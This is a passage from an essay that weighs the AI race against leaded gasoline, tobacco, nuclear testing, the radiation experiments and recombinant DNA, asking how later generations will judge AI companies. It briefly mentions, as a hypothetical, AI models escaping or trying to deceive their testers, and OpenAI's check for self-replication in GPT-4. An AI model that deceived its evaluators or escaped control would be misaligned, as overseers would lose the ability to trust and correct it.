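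The heads of the largest American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York that December and brought in a public relations firm, Hill and Knowlton. On January 4, 1954, they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They claimed there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, called the public's health "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to pay for research. Nriagu compares this strategy to Kehoe's, since in both cases an industry demanded proof and then paid for much of the science meant to supply it.

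Some of the companies' own employees disagreed. In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had reviewed the published research and concluded that it tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson wrote that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. A 1969 memo from the same company contained the line "Doubt is our product". Even so, in 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies each testified to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

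The cigarette industry had alternatives too. In the 1970s, scientists at Liggett & Myers developed a cigarette whose tar caused far fewer tumors in mice, but the company never sold it. James Mold, who helped lead the project, later testified that the company's lawyers feared that selling a safer cigarette would amount to admitting that the others were dangerous.

### Ronald Fisher's gene

Some people who defended cigarettes believed what they said. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, argued in the late 1950s that smoking and lung cancer might be correlated because some gene made people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. He pointed out that identical twins had more similar smoking habits than fraternal twins. Fisher was right that correlation does not prove causation.

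In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and several colleagues showed how strong such a gene would have to be. Smokers got lung cancer at about nine times the rate of nonsmokers. Suppose that smoking was harmless and the gene explained the whole difference. Write *p* for the share of smokers who carry it, *q* for the share of nonsmokers who do, and *R* for the number of times it multiplies a person's risk. The rate among smokers divided by the rate among nonsmokers would then be

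(1 + *p*(*R* − 1)) ÷ (1 + *q*(*R* − 1)).

However large *R* is, this ratio can never exceed *p* ÷ *q*. The gene therefore had to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers to produce a ratio of nine. If a tenth of nonsmokers carried it, at least nine-tenths of smokers would have to. Nobody had found such a gene. A gene also could not explain why quitting smoking lowered people's risk.

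Fisher was a pipe smoker and a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers. If Anyone Builds It asks whether he knew on some level that his argument was bad, and answers only "Maybe". Many people judge him less harshly than the executives because he published his reasoning, so other scientists could and did refute it, while nobody outside the companies could refute memos they had never seen. But Fisher was eminent, and executives could use his doubt whether or not it was sincere. Defenders of cigarettes were still citing his argument to Congress after he died.

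### The settlement and the fraud ruling

The World Health Organization estimates that smoking kills more than seven million people a year, including over a million killed by secondhand smoke. The US Surgeon General formally declared in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, but for the next thirty years tobacco companies won almost every lawsuit that smokers brought. Juries tended to think that smokers had known the risk and taken it anyway.

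Thousands of pages of internal papers from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson leaked in 1994, and lawyers for the states soon forced the industry to hand over many more. In November 1998 the four largest companies, without admitting wrongdoing, agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. They also accepted limits on advertising, closed their joint research and lobbying organizations, and made millions of documents public.

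The memos certainly mattered, since the harm itself had been public knowledge for decades, but the states had also changed the legal argument. They sued to recover what they had spent on sick smokers, so the companies could not argue that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke.

In 2006 federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the leading cigarette companies had broken racketeering law. She found that for about fifty years they had deceived the public about addiction, "light" cigarettes, their marketing to young people, and the dangers of smoking and secondhand smoke. She wrote that they had sold their lethal product "with zeal, with deception, with a single-minded focus on their financial success". An earlier appeal had barred her from taking away their past profits, so she ordered them to publish corrections, which they began to do in 2017.

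Kessler's legal findings rest on the deception, because selling cigarettes was and is legal. But her anger comes from the deaths, and a less harmful lie would probably not have led her to write more than 1,600 pages. Concealment mattered so much with cigarettes because people who learned early enough that smoking causes cancer could quit or never start. Nriagu thinks leaded gasoline was worse in this respect, because a child breathing exhaust on a city street could do nothing with the information. AI is like leaded gasoline here, since no one can personally opt out of an AI catastrophe.

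### Where the AI race matches

Competition drove the lead companies much as it drives the AI companies. In 1923 Irénée du Pont told his technical director to treat the lead project like a war order because "every day saved means one day advantage over possible competition". Hayhurst made a version of the China argument in a private letter in 1925. He agreed that getting lead out of people's bodies was a wholesome aim, but thought the country had to let such products proceed "if we are to survive among the nations".

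Like the lead industry, AI companies pay for much of the research into whether their products are safe, and they decide which outsiders see those products first. But the Ethyl Corporation could block a government agency's report, whereas Anthropic cannot veto what its resident evaluators publish. AI companies' staff also publish alarming results about their own models, which Kehoe's laboratory did not do for lead.

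The builders' claim that somebody else would build the technology anyway resembles Kettering's claim that nothing could replace lead. Both make the dangerous course look like the only one. Historians could show that Kettering's claim was false because his own files contradicted it. Nobody has found an equivalent memo from an AI company. The comparison would be much closer if a memo showed executives privately agreeing that a joint pause would work while telling Congress that it could not. Lawsuits made the tobacco companies' papers public, and the nonprofits' suit in California could do the same for the AI companies' papers if it gets far enough.

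### Where it does not

AI companies have publicly acknowledged the danger, and Amodei and Altman have said that their technology could be catastrophic. By contrast, Midgley washed his hands in tetraethyl lead to show that it was harmless, and the cigarette makers bought space in 400 newspapers to cast doubt on the cancer studies. Coxon says that AI executives sound more frightened in private. That would be a kind of concealment, but understating a danger they have publicly called enormous is far from denying it. Amodei's remark about cigarette and opioid companies was about their silence, which he has largely avoided.

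The kind of catastrophe that Yudkowsky and Soares predict also has not happened, though AI has caused some real damage. By contrast, five men had died before the lead conference met, and hospitals were already treating many lung cancer patients when Doll and Hill began their study. Henderson could cite centuries of experience with lead poisoning, while Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue from analogies and a few small incidents. Their case is therefore harder to prove, and people can reasonably be less sure of it than Henderson was of his.

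It also makes Kehoe's rule more dangerous. The rule worked badly even for leaded gasoline, which did terrible harm for half a century but was a mistake people could reverse. Once refiners removed the lead, the average lead level in young American children's blood fell by more than three-quarters in about twenty years. If an AI system kills everyone, the proof that Kehoe asked for will arrive too late for anyone to use.

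The odds of harm are different too. Almost every American child born in the late 1960s absorbed enough lead that doctors would worry about it today. A race with a 10% risk of catastrophe would most likely end without one, and later generations would then be judging a gamble that had succeeded. Lead and cigarettes offer no precedent for condemning such a gamble, because both did the damage that critics had warned of.

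If the Ethyl Corporation had been as candid as Anthropic, it would have told newspapers in January 1923 that its new gasoline had perhaps a one-in-ten chance of poisoning the nation's children, that it was working hard on the problem and would welcome regulation, and that sales would begin the next month. We would think better of the company for its honesty, but few of us would think it should have gone ahead.

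The candor might still have done a great deal of good. New York City and Philadelphia banned leaded gasoline within days of learning about the deaths in New Jersey, so officials did act when they had the facts. They lifted the bans after experts told them the fuel was safe. If AI does the harm its builders warn about, no government will be able to say that the companies told it AI was safe.

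## Nuclear tests and radiation experiments: risks taken in an arms race

The American nuclear program is a closer parallel to the AI race than leaded gasoline is, because its leaders put other people at risk out of fear that a rival, first Nazi Germany and then the Soviet Union, would get ahead. General Motors faced no foreign power that would sell leaded gasoline if it held back. The nuclear program differs from the AI race mainly in that a government ran it and kept most of it secret, whereas AI companies are private and speak fairly openly about their fears.

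Unlike lead and cigarettes, the program also involved some risks that did no detectable harm. Later generations have condemned some of these risks and almost forgotten others.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, a few physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work out how an atomic bomb might function. One of them, Edward Teller, pointed out that the explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the whole atmosphere would burn. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this would not happen, but people on the project kept worrying. Just before the first test, code-named Trinity, in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly offered bets on whether the bomb would burn the whole world or only New Mexico.

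Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the fullest calculation at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. A fire spreads only if the burning part gains heat faster than it loses it, so they divided the rate of loss by the rate of gain to get a "safety factor", which would have to fall below 1 for a fire to spread. The gain comes from fusing nitrogen, and they deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacts far more easily than they expected. The loss comes mainly from fast electrons, which give off radiation. The lowest safety factor they found was about 1.6, at a temperature above 100 billion degrees, at least a thousand times hotter than a fission bomb. They argued that even at that temperature, a further kind of energy loss would put the fire out.

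"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", a 1946 Los Alamos report, concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a nuclear reaction to spread through the air. But it ended by saying that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments made "further work on the subject highly desirable". Häggström compares this ending to the 2023 technical report on GPT-4, in which OpenAI wrote that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that more research was needed. OpenAI released the model anyway.

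The comparison is a little unfair to the physicists. Their report is dated August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, so nobody could have ignored its last sentence before the test. Earlier calculations had given the same answer. The physicists also had a physical argument that the disaster could not happen, whereas OpenAI had only looked for a dangerous ability and not found it.

The figure people usually quote for the risk is three in a million. It comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, head of the project's Chicago laboratory. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million, and the scientists calculated a chance slightly lower than that. Bethe later rejected the story, saying there had never been any such probability because igniting the atmosphere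 was impossible.

Bethe was right about the atmosphere. Before the test, though, a careful person also had to allow for a mistake in the calculation. Suppose there was one chance in 1,000 of a serious mistake, and one in 100 that the air would burn if there was one. The risk from mistakes alone would then be

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000,

or ten in a million, more than three times Compton's limit. To get below that limit, the physicists had to be extraordinarily sure of their own reasoning.

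Compton's limit, if Buck reported it correctly, is far below the estimates AI researchers now give. Hubinger's 10% is more than 30,000 times higher, though it covers a decade of work by a whole industry rather than a single test. Compton had joined the project because he feared a German bomb, but he wrote in his 1956 memoir that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

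Hardly anyone now condemns the physicists for this gamble. People who criticize Trinity are usually thinking of Hiroshima or the families who lived downwind of the test. Perhaps the physicists escape blame because the danger turned out not to exist, or because they worked hard to rule it out. If their effort is the reason, AI companies can't expect the same treatment, since nobody has an equivalent calculation for superintelligence.

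### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it governed on behalf of the United Nations. The test, Castle Bravo, was supposed to release about 6 megatons, the energy of 6 million tons of TNT. It released about 15, a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb.

The designers had misjudged the lithium in the bomb. About 40% of it was lithium-6, which absorbs a neutron and produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They expected the rest, lithium-7, to do almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron, so it supplied extra fuel and extra neutrons to keep the reaction going.

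Radioactive coral dust fell on Rongelap, an atoll about 100 miles away, and then on others farther east. The military evacuated 28 American servicemen from a nearby atoll the next day and the people of Rongelap the day after. Many of the islanders had burns and lost their hair, and most of the youngest children later developed growths on the thyroid gland. The dust also fell on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which had been outside the announced danger zone. All 23 crew members became ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. At the end of March, Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told reporters that the islanders seemed "well and happy" and that the boat must have been inside the danger zone.

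Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about threats to humanity's survival, has noted that the same scientific community got the calculation about the atmosphere right and the one about lithium wrong. The Bravo bomb was two and a half times as strong as expected. An error that large would have more than cancelled a safety factor of 1.6, although the factor fell that low only at temperatures no bomb could reach. The Los Alamos physicists were among the best in the world, so Bravo is a good reason to distrust any argument that experts would surely have noticed a fatal flaw.

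The physics error accounts for only part of the harm. Before the much smaller tests of 1946, the military had moved the people of Rongelap away as a precaution. In 1954 it left them at home, and the commanders went ahead even though forecasters had warned that the winds were becoming less favorable. Few people blame anyone for the lithium mistake, which was an honest one, but it is much harder to excuse leaving families downwind of the largest bomb the United States had ever tested.

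### Counting the victims of fallout

The nuclear powers exploded more than 500 bombs in the atmosphere between 1945 and 1980. Doctors cannot tell a cancer caused by fallout from any other cancer, so researchers usually estimate how much radiation people absorbed and multiply it by the risk per unit of radiation.

Estimates of the harm from fallout vary widely. The US National Cancer Institute estimated that radioactive iodine from the Nevada tests would eventually cause about 49,000 thyroid cancers, with a plausible range of 11,000 to 212,000. Few thyroid cancers are fatal. A 2005 government study estimated that all fallout would cause about 11,000 cancer deaths among Americans. The economist Keith Meyers compared death rates in counties with more and less radioactive milk and estimated that fallout caused 340,000 to 460,000 deaths in the United States by 1973. International Physicians for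 the Prevention of Nuclear War, a group that campaigned against the bomb, predicted that fallout would eventually cause 2.4 million cancer deaths worldwide.

Even by the lowest of these figures, the tests killed thousands of people who never agreed to take part. But lead and cigarettes have each killed far more. If AI did no more harm than the tests, some people would condemn the race and others would say the benefits justified the harm.

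### The Cold War race defence

In April 1957 the doctor and Nobel Peace Prize winner Albert Schweitzer broadcast an appeal against nuclear testing. Willard Libby, a chemist who sat on the AEC, replied in an open letter that fallout carried some risk, but an extremely small one compared with the risk of annihilation if free countries gave up the weapons that protected them. Bessent made a cruder version of the same argument when he said America can't pause AI because China won't.

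Andrei Sakharov, who had designed hydrogen bombs for the Soviet Union, estimated in 1958 that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually kill about 10,000 people, most of them in later generations. By that estimate, the 15-megaton Castle Bravo test alone would kill about 150,000. Thousands of scientists signed the American chemist Linus Pauling's petition against nuclear testing.

The race defence depends on how close the rival is, and American officials often got this wrong. They started the Manhattan Project, the wartime program to build the atomic bomb, because they feared Germany would build one. By the end of 1944 they had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near having one, and Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project for that reason. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned against a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, when the United States was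 ahead. Officials also underestimated the Soviet Union, which tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than most American analysts expected. Relying on the race defence may therefore mean overestimating a rival, though a government that ignores the defence may be surprised by a rival's progress.

The Cold War also shows that rivals can agree on limits while they go on competing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union informally stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union started again in September 1961 and the next month exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever. In August 1963 the three countries signed a formal treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and this time they kept to it. But France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

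The 1963 treaty did not end the arms race. The Americans and Soviets moved their tests underground and carried out more of them after the treaty than before. They could agree to ban atmospheric tests partly because each could detect the other's from far away. A complete ban would have needed inspections on each other's territory, which they could not agree on. AI training leaves no radioactive dust, so governments would find a limit on it harder to check. That makes the treaty a less encouraging precedent than it seems. But it does show that the race defence can be sincere and still fail to justify a particular danger, since the weapons programme Libby defended continued without the fallout.

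The uranium miners are a clearer example. Miners in the western United States dug the ore for American bombs in badly ventilated mines full of radioactive radon gas. At least several hundred of them died of lung cancer. In its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* (1995), the federal Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that the government knew radon at those levels was hazardous but neither required ventilation nor warned the miners adequately. Better ventilation would have raised the price of uranium but would hardly have helped Moscow, so the race defence does not cover this failure, whatever one thinks of the bomb.

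Early nuclear testing is a less clear precedent than leaded gasoline because people still argue about the bomb itself. Many credit nuclear weapons with preventing a third world war, while others think the world was lucky to avoid one. Most people who know the history think the government was wrong to endanger and mislead miners and islanders, but there is no similar agreement that it should have stayed out of the arms race.

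### Apologies and payments

In 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act and apologized to the people it covered. The government offered $50,000 to people who had lived downwind of the Nevada tests and developed certain cancers, $75,000 to workers who had been present at tests, and $100,000 to uranium miners. Claimants did not have to prove that radiation had caused their illness, which most could not have done.

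The program lapsed in June 2024. Congress revived and expanded it in July 2025, raising the payment for people downwind to $100,000 and adding people made ill by nuclear waste in parts of Missouri, Kentucky, Tennessee and Alaska. The expansion also covered New Mexico's downwinders for the first time, almost eighty years after the Trinity test.

The people of the Marshall Islands have fared worse. The United States agreed in the 1980s to provide $150 million for them. A special tribunal later awarded more than $2 billion in damages but did not have the money to pay most of it.

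Congress's apology is weaker evidence of condemnation than it may seem, because Congress accepted responsibility for harm that people had suffered for the sake of national security without saying that the tests were a mistake. Governments similarly compensate people whose houses they knock down to build a road, often while insisting that the road was a good idea.

### Judging people by the rules of their time

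In 1993 the journalist Eileen Welsome identified five hospital patients whom government researchers had secretly injected with plutonium in the 1940s. Reports of other experiments followed, including some in which researchers had fed radioactive oatmeal to mentally disabled patients and irradiated prisoners' testicles. In January 1994 President Bill Clinton appointed 14 people, mostly experts in medicine, ethics, law and history, to investigate. They held 16 public meetings, heard more than 200 witnesses and identified nearly 4,000 radiation experiments that the government had sponsored between 1944 and 1974.

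Clinton also asked the committee which standards it should use to judge the radiation experiments. This made its work unusually relevant to predictions about AI, because it had to judge the past officially, which later generations usually do informally. The *ACHRE Report* called this "the problem of retrospective moral judgment". Applying today's rules to people who never heard of them seems unfair, but using only the rules of the time might excuse almost anything.

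The committee used three kinds of standard, which the American Academy of Health Physics' *Professional Ethics* (1996) reprints:

- Basic ethical principles that apply to the past as well as the present.
- The policies that government departments had at the time.
- Rules of professional ethics that were widely accepted at the time.

The committee listed six basic principles. People ought not to treat others as mere means, deceive them, or inflict harm or the risk of it. They ought to promote welfare and prevent harm, treat people fairly and with equal respect, and respect their right to decide for themselves. The committee did not rank the principles, and any of them can give way when it conflicts with another.

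In *A Theory of International Bioethics*, the philosopher Robert Baker (1998) objected to the basis for this list. The committee had described basic principles as ones "that all morally serious individuals accept". If principles bind people because everyone accepts them, they do not bind an era that did not accept them, and anthropologists have found that different societies accept different principles. Baker wanted to give the condemnation of the Nazi doctors who experimented on prisoners a better foundation, not to excuse anybody. He proposed a foundation of rules that people could negotiate with one another.

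Baker's objection does not affect the committee's other two standards, which hold officials to rules that they or their professions had adopted. The AEC said in 1947 that researchers should obtain consent and record it in writing. An agency that adopts a policy, the committee argued, "in effect promises to make reasonable efforts to abide by it", and breaking such a promise is wrong in any era.

Later generations could likewise condemn the AI companies without any new moral ideas. They could appeal to the companies' own published safety policies and to the widely accepted principle that nobody should put others in serious danger without a very good reason. The companies could reply that they revised their policies openly rather than quietly ignoring them, as the AEC did. They could also point out that all of the committee's principles have exceptions, and that one of those principles is to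 promote welfare.

The committee took the national security defence seriously, but found no government policy from the period that allowed researchers to skip consent on those grounds. Officials had discussed consent at the highest levels and hadn't asked for such an exception. If they had believed that the Cold War required secret experiments on patients, someone would probably have written an exception into the rules.

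The committee also separated the wrongness of an act from the blame its author deserves, and named several things that can reduce blame:

- People may not have known the relevant facts.
- Their culture may have kept them from seeing that something was wrong, in a way they could not reasonably have been expected to overcome.
- Others may have worked out only later what a general principle requires in a particular kind of case.
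- An organization may have divided up its work so vaguely that nobody clearly had the duty to act.

Leaders of AI companies would have trouble using most of these excuses. They have said publicly that the danger is real, and critics tell them almost daily that they are doing wrong. They could more plausibly say that responsibility was unclear, since slowing the whole race was a job for governments. The companies have asked governments to do that job, so this excuse is stronger for them than it was for the AEC, which could have enforced its own rule.

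### Eighteen patients

Between 1945 and 1947, researchers injected plutonium into 18 patients at hospitals in Rochester, Chicago, San Francisco and Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They wanted to protect bomb workers by learning how to use the amount of plutonium in a worker's urine to work out how much he had absorbed, so they measured how much the patients excreted. The researchers expected the patients to die soon of the illnesses they already had, but some lived for decades.

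The committee found no evidence that the injections had injured anyone, and it agreed that the results still help to protect nuclear workers. But nobody had told the patients that they were part of an experiment that would not help them. The committee wrote that people used in research without their consent "were wronged even if they were not harmed", and it saw no reason why the researchers could not have pursued the same goals honestly. Michael Yesley, a lawyer at Los Alamos, summarized this reasoning in *"Ethical Harm" and the Plutonium Injection Experiments* (Los Alamos Science, 1995).

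Yesley worked for one of the institutions involved, but he did not defend what the researchers did. He thought most of the patients, or others in their place, would probably have agreed if someone had told them that the risk was small and the work would protect people defending the country. Their story in the 1990s, he wrote, would then have been about their contribution, not exploitation. This makes the failure to ask for consent look worse, because the researchers could easily have avoided the wrong. It hardly matters to the patients' families that most patients might have agreed.

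The Advisory Committee was fairly gentle with the researchers, since many doctors in the 1940s used patients in research without asking them. It considered officials and researchers less blameworthy if they had reason to think the research might help the patient, or thought it carried little or no risk. It was harsher about the AEC's decision in 1947 to keep the injections secret, which it found evidently had little to do with national security. Officials worried about embarrassment and lawsuits, and their secrecy prevented the patients and their families from seeking redress. The committee recommended that the government apologize to the families and compensate them, which it would not have recommended for the lack of consent alone.

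The plutonium case is a precedent for condemning people who caused no physical injury, but a narrow one, because the committee condemned the deception rather than the size of the risk. A company that tells everybody it is taking a 10% risk does not deceive them. It still exposes them to the risk without their consent, but asking one hospital patient for consent was easy, and Häggström has shown how difficult it is to ask eight billion people.

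### The Green Run

The committee also examined cases in which researchers exposed whole towns to radiation. The Hanford plant in Washington State made plutonium for bombs. After the Soviet test in 1949, the Air Force wanted to find out whether it could use the radioactive gases from Soviet plutonium plants to locate them and estimate their output. Hanford's emissions had become too low for a useful trial, so in October the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric, which ran the plant, agreed to raise them for one night.

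Workers normally let used uranium fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before dissolving it to extract the plutonium, so that most of its radioactive iodine would decay. For this experiment they waited only 16 days, which is why they called it the Green Run. They also left the scrubbers off, which usually removed about 90% of the iodine from the exhaust. In the early morning of December 3, 1949, about 8,000 curies of iodine-131 went up the smokestack, probably more than on any other single day in the plant's history.

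The planners had wanted steady, moderate winds to carry the radioactive gas away, but it lingered over the area for several days. On some plants the radioactivity briefly reached 400 times the level Hanford's experts considered safe for livestock to eat over a long period. Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, reported that the danger to workers had been negligible but that his safety staff would resist another release. He did not know that people, especially children, absorb most of their radioactive iodine from the milk of cows that have grazed on contaminated grass. Jack Healy, who had given the order to go ahead, later said Parker would have objected strongly if he had known this.

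According to the Advisory Committee, it is hard to say what the government gained from the Green Run. A 1952 AEC report on detection methods mentioned it only in a list of uses of a certain instrument.

Nobody told the people living near Hanford about the Green Run, and they found out only in 1986, when activists persuaded the government to release 19,000 pages of records. Investigators later discovered several hundred other secret releases around the country. The Advisory Committee concluded that any health effects of the Green Run were too slight to distinguish from disease with other causes. The Green Run released about a hundredth as much iodine as Hanford's ordinary operations did between 1945 and 1947, during the rush to make bombs.

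Yet the committee said that "the greatest casualty of the Green Run" was the distrust it created. People who had lived there told the committee that they felt violated and wondered what else the government was hiding. Hanford had hidden other things, including a 1946 visit to local farms by a biologist disguised as a Department of Agriculture official, who secretly measured the radioactive iodine in the animals' thyroid glands. He described the two security agents who went with him as the best straight-faced liars he had ever known. In 1954 Parker warned that the government might have to close parts of the Columbia River to fishing, but Hanford published no figures on the contaminated fish for many years, partly to avoid bad publicity.

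The committee accepted that some secrecy was justified, since telling the Soviet Union how America meant to find its plants could have helped the Soviets hide them. But it distinguished between hiding a dangerous activity's purpose, its methods, and the danger itself. The government kept its bomb designs secret while often warning the public about bomb tests. It could similarly have told people near Hanford to stay indoors for a day without telling them why.

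This distinction applies well to AI. A company has good reasons to hide how it builds its models, because rivals or criminals could copy its methods, but those reasons do not justify hiding that a model has escaped or tried to deceive its testers. By this standard, the AI companies have behaved much better than the AEC, though OpenAI's lack of a formal policy for reporting serious incidents was a poor sign.

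The Green Run is also a better guide than the plutonium injections to what later generations might expect of AI companies. The committee did not think individual informed consent could apply to a release that affected a whole region. It asked instead for warning, public review and records that people could check. A warning would let people near a planned release close their windows, change what they ate, leave for a while or argue against the plan, whereas someone who reads about AI risk can only argue against the plan.

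Unlike the patients, the people around Hanford had many other grievances against the plant, which probably made the Green Run look worse. If the public already distrusts the AI companies over jobs, electricity bills and copyright, even a near-accident that harmed nobody might lead people to condemn them.

### Whom to blame

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments readily agreed that the government had wronged people, but its members disagreed about whether to blame individuals. Allen Buchanan, a philosopher who worked for the committee, argued that it should be willing to blame them. At the tenth meeting, members discussed Charles Wilson, who adopted strict rules on consent as secretary of defense in 1953 but seemed to have done little to enforce them.

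Buchanan thought that if the government had violated people's rights, someone must have failed in a duty to protect them. He worried that blaming only "the government" would make it sound like something separate from the people in it. Future officials would also be more careful if they knew they might be held personally responsible. He suggested that if the evidence against Wilson was too thin, the committee could say that someone at the top of the department had failed, without saying who.

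Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer on the committee, had long been sure that the government had wronged people, but Wilson was dead and could not defend himself. Feinberg preferred to publish the whole story and let readers judge for themselves. Philip Russell, a former Army doctor, pointed out that documents tend to name the people who proposed good rules. The people who blocked those rules, and who perhaps deserved most of the blame, had left no trace.

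Henry Royal, a specialist in nuclear medicine, pointed out that Wilson could be seen as a villain for failing to enforce his rules or a saint for writing them at all. He worried that if the committee condemned Wilson, officials might learn never to propose a good policy unless they were certain they could carry it out. Critics of Anthropic risk teaching companies the same lesson when they attack it for weakening its safety commitments while paying less attention to companies that promised less. But if nobody may criticize a broken promise, companies can make promises freely for the publicity. The sensible answer is to give some credit for the promise and some blame for breaking it, which is roughly what Buchanan proposed when he suggested giving an agency "a mixed report card".

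Buchanan's essay on the dispute, *The Controversy over Retrospective Moral Judgment* (1996), describes the committee as divided on individual blame throughout its work. In its final report, the committee called "government officials and investigators" blameworthy for failing to protect patients in research that could not help them, but it judged the officials and investigators as a group.

Tom Beauchamp, another philosopher, agreed in *Looking Back and Judging Our Predecessors* (1996) that people can be responsible for what they did half a century earlier. But he complained that the committee had said a great deal about wrongdoing and too little about culpability. It had listed the excuses without carefully working out who was entitled to them. He was much harder on the University of California at San Francisco, where doctors had given some of the plutonium injections, because its own fact-finding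 committee reached no significant judgment about wrongdoing or blame.

Beauchamp's criticism is fair, but Feinberg and Russell had good reason to be cautious, because they were reconstructing decisions from incomplete files forty years later, when many of the people involved were dead. Historians of the AI race will probably have much better evidence. Altman and Amodei have put their views in essays and interviews, courts may order the companies to hand over internal messages, and if the warnings about the next few years are right, most of the people responsible will still be alive to answer questions. That would make it easier both to blame the guilty and to clear people who argued for caution and lost.

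## What the comparisons assume and leave out

Historians may one day have the evidence to judge the AI race fairly. People who predict their judgment today mostly have to rely on comparisons. Written out step by step, the argument is:

- Later generations condemned certain past practices.
- Those practices shared certain features, such as a known danger, a rival to beat, and victims who had no say.
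- The AI race has the same features.
- So later generations will condemn the AI race too.

Comparisons with past cases can be good arguments. We expect a new puppy to chew shoes because many others have, and we also know about puppies that didn't. Critics chose leaded gasoline and cigarettes because those cases ended badly, which is like learning about puppies only from owners who complained. *The end is nigh* (2025), the Spectator's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, started from the opposite assumption, that people who scream that the sky is falling "can safely be ignored". The reviewer made an exception for Yudkowsky, who had taken superintelligence seriously before almost anyone else.

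### How often warnings come true

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University reviewed 31 public controversies over the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971, including one over nuclear testing. With a generation's hindsight, he judged 18 of the warnings right and 13 wrong, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*.

The analogy leaves out those 13 cases. Suppose that in all 18 cases of real danger, the industry had insisted that it could not afford to stop. If it had also said so in 12 of the 13 false alarms, we would learn almost nothing from the claim, because 60% of the cases where the industry made it (18 of 30) would be real dangers, compared with 58% of all warnings. If it had said so in only 2 of the false alarms, the share would be 90% (18 of 20). Someone who studies only the 18 real dangers cannot know which of these is closer to the truth.

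Mazur looked for features that did separate the two groups. Warnings were more often right if they came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution rather than from a government agent or a citizens' group. They were also more often right if they appeared on their own rather than when the news was already full of other health scares. The amount of hype made no difference. The AI warnings have mixed results on these tests. Some come from scientists at leading laboratories, but a 10% chance of extinction is a personal judgment rather than a research result, and the warnings have not appeared in isolation. Mazur's tests are only rough guides. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT did badly on both, yet much of the modern environmental movement grew out of it.

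Other researchers think false alarms are much rarer. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of case studies in which authorities had ignored early warnings. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones. For a later volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms. They counted a case only if a government had acted on the warning and scientists were later highly confident that the risk did not exist. Four cases met both conditions. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled.

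Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that this method had labeled many uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. The figure of 4 in 88 also isn't the chance that a warning is false, because Hansen and Tickner did not start from warnings in general, and they excluded alarms that no government acted on. If superintelligence turned out to be harmless before any country had passed a law against it, their method would not count the present alarm as false.

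One of the four, the swine flu scare of 1976, shows how an argument from past cases can fail. A soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a flu strain similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Experts said that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. They probably knew of no exceptions because a strain that failed to spread would usually have vanished before anyone identified it. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people got the vaccine. The epidemic never came, and the vaccination campaign led to some deaths.

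None of these tallies includes a warning of human extinction. All such warnings so far have been wrong, but that is not reassuring, because nobody would be alive to count one that had come true.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, creating recombinant DNA. Some feared that the technique might turn harmless bacteria into germs that caused cancer, produced poisons or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 a group of American scientists called for a halt to certain experiments, and researchers around the world complied. The following February, scientists, lawyers, officials and journalists met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, and agreed that the work should resume under strict rules.

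Paul Berg and Maxine Singer helped raise the alarm about recombinant DNA. Twenty years later, in *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995), they wrote that scientists had done "literally millions of experiments" without any documented hazard to public health. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, judged that the fears appear to have been "greatly overstated". Recombinant DNA has given us human insulin and new vaccines, and hardly anyone thinks badly of the scientists who developed it.

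Yet the case had several of the features that critics find in the AI race. Experts warned of disaster, researchers stood to gain from going ahead, and the public had little say. Francis Black of Yale made a version of the builders' argument about cures at an earlier Asilomar meeting, in 1973. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, he complained that safety precautions would delay progress, and said that researchers who believed in their mission of controlling cancer ought "to accept some risk".

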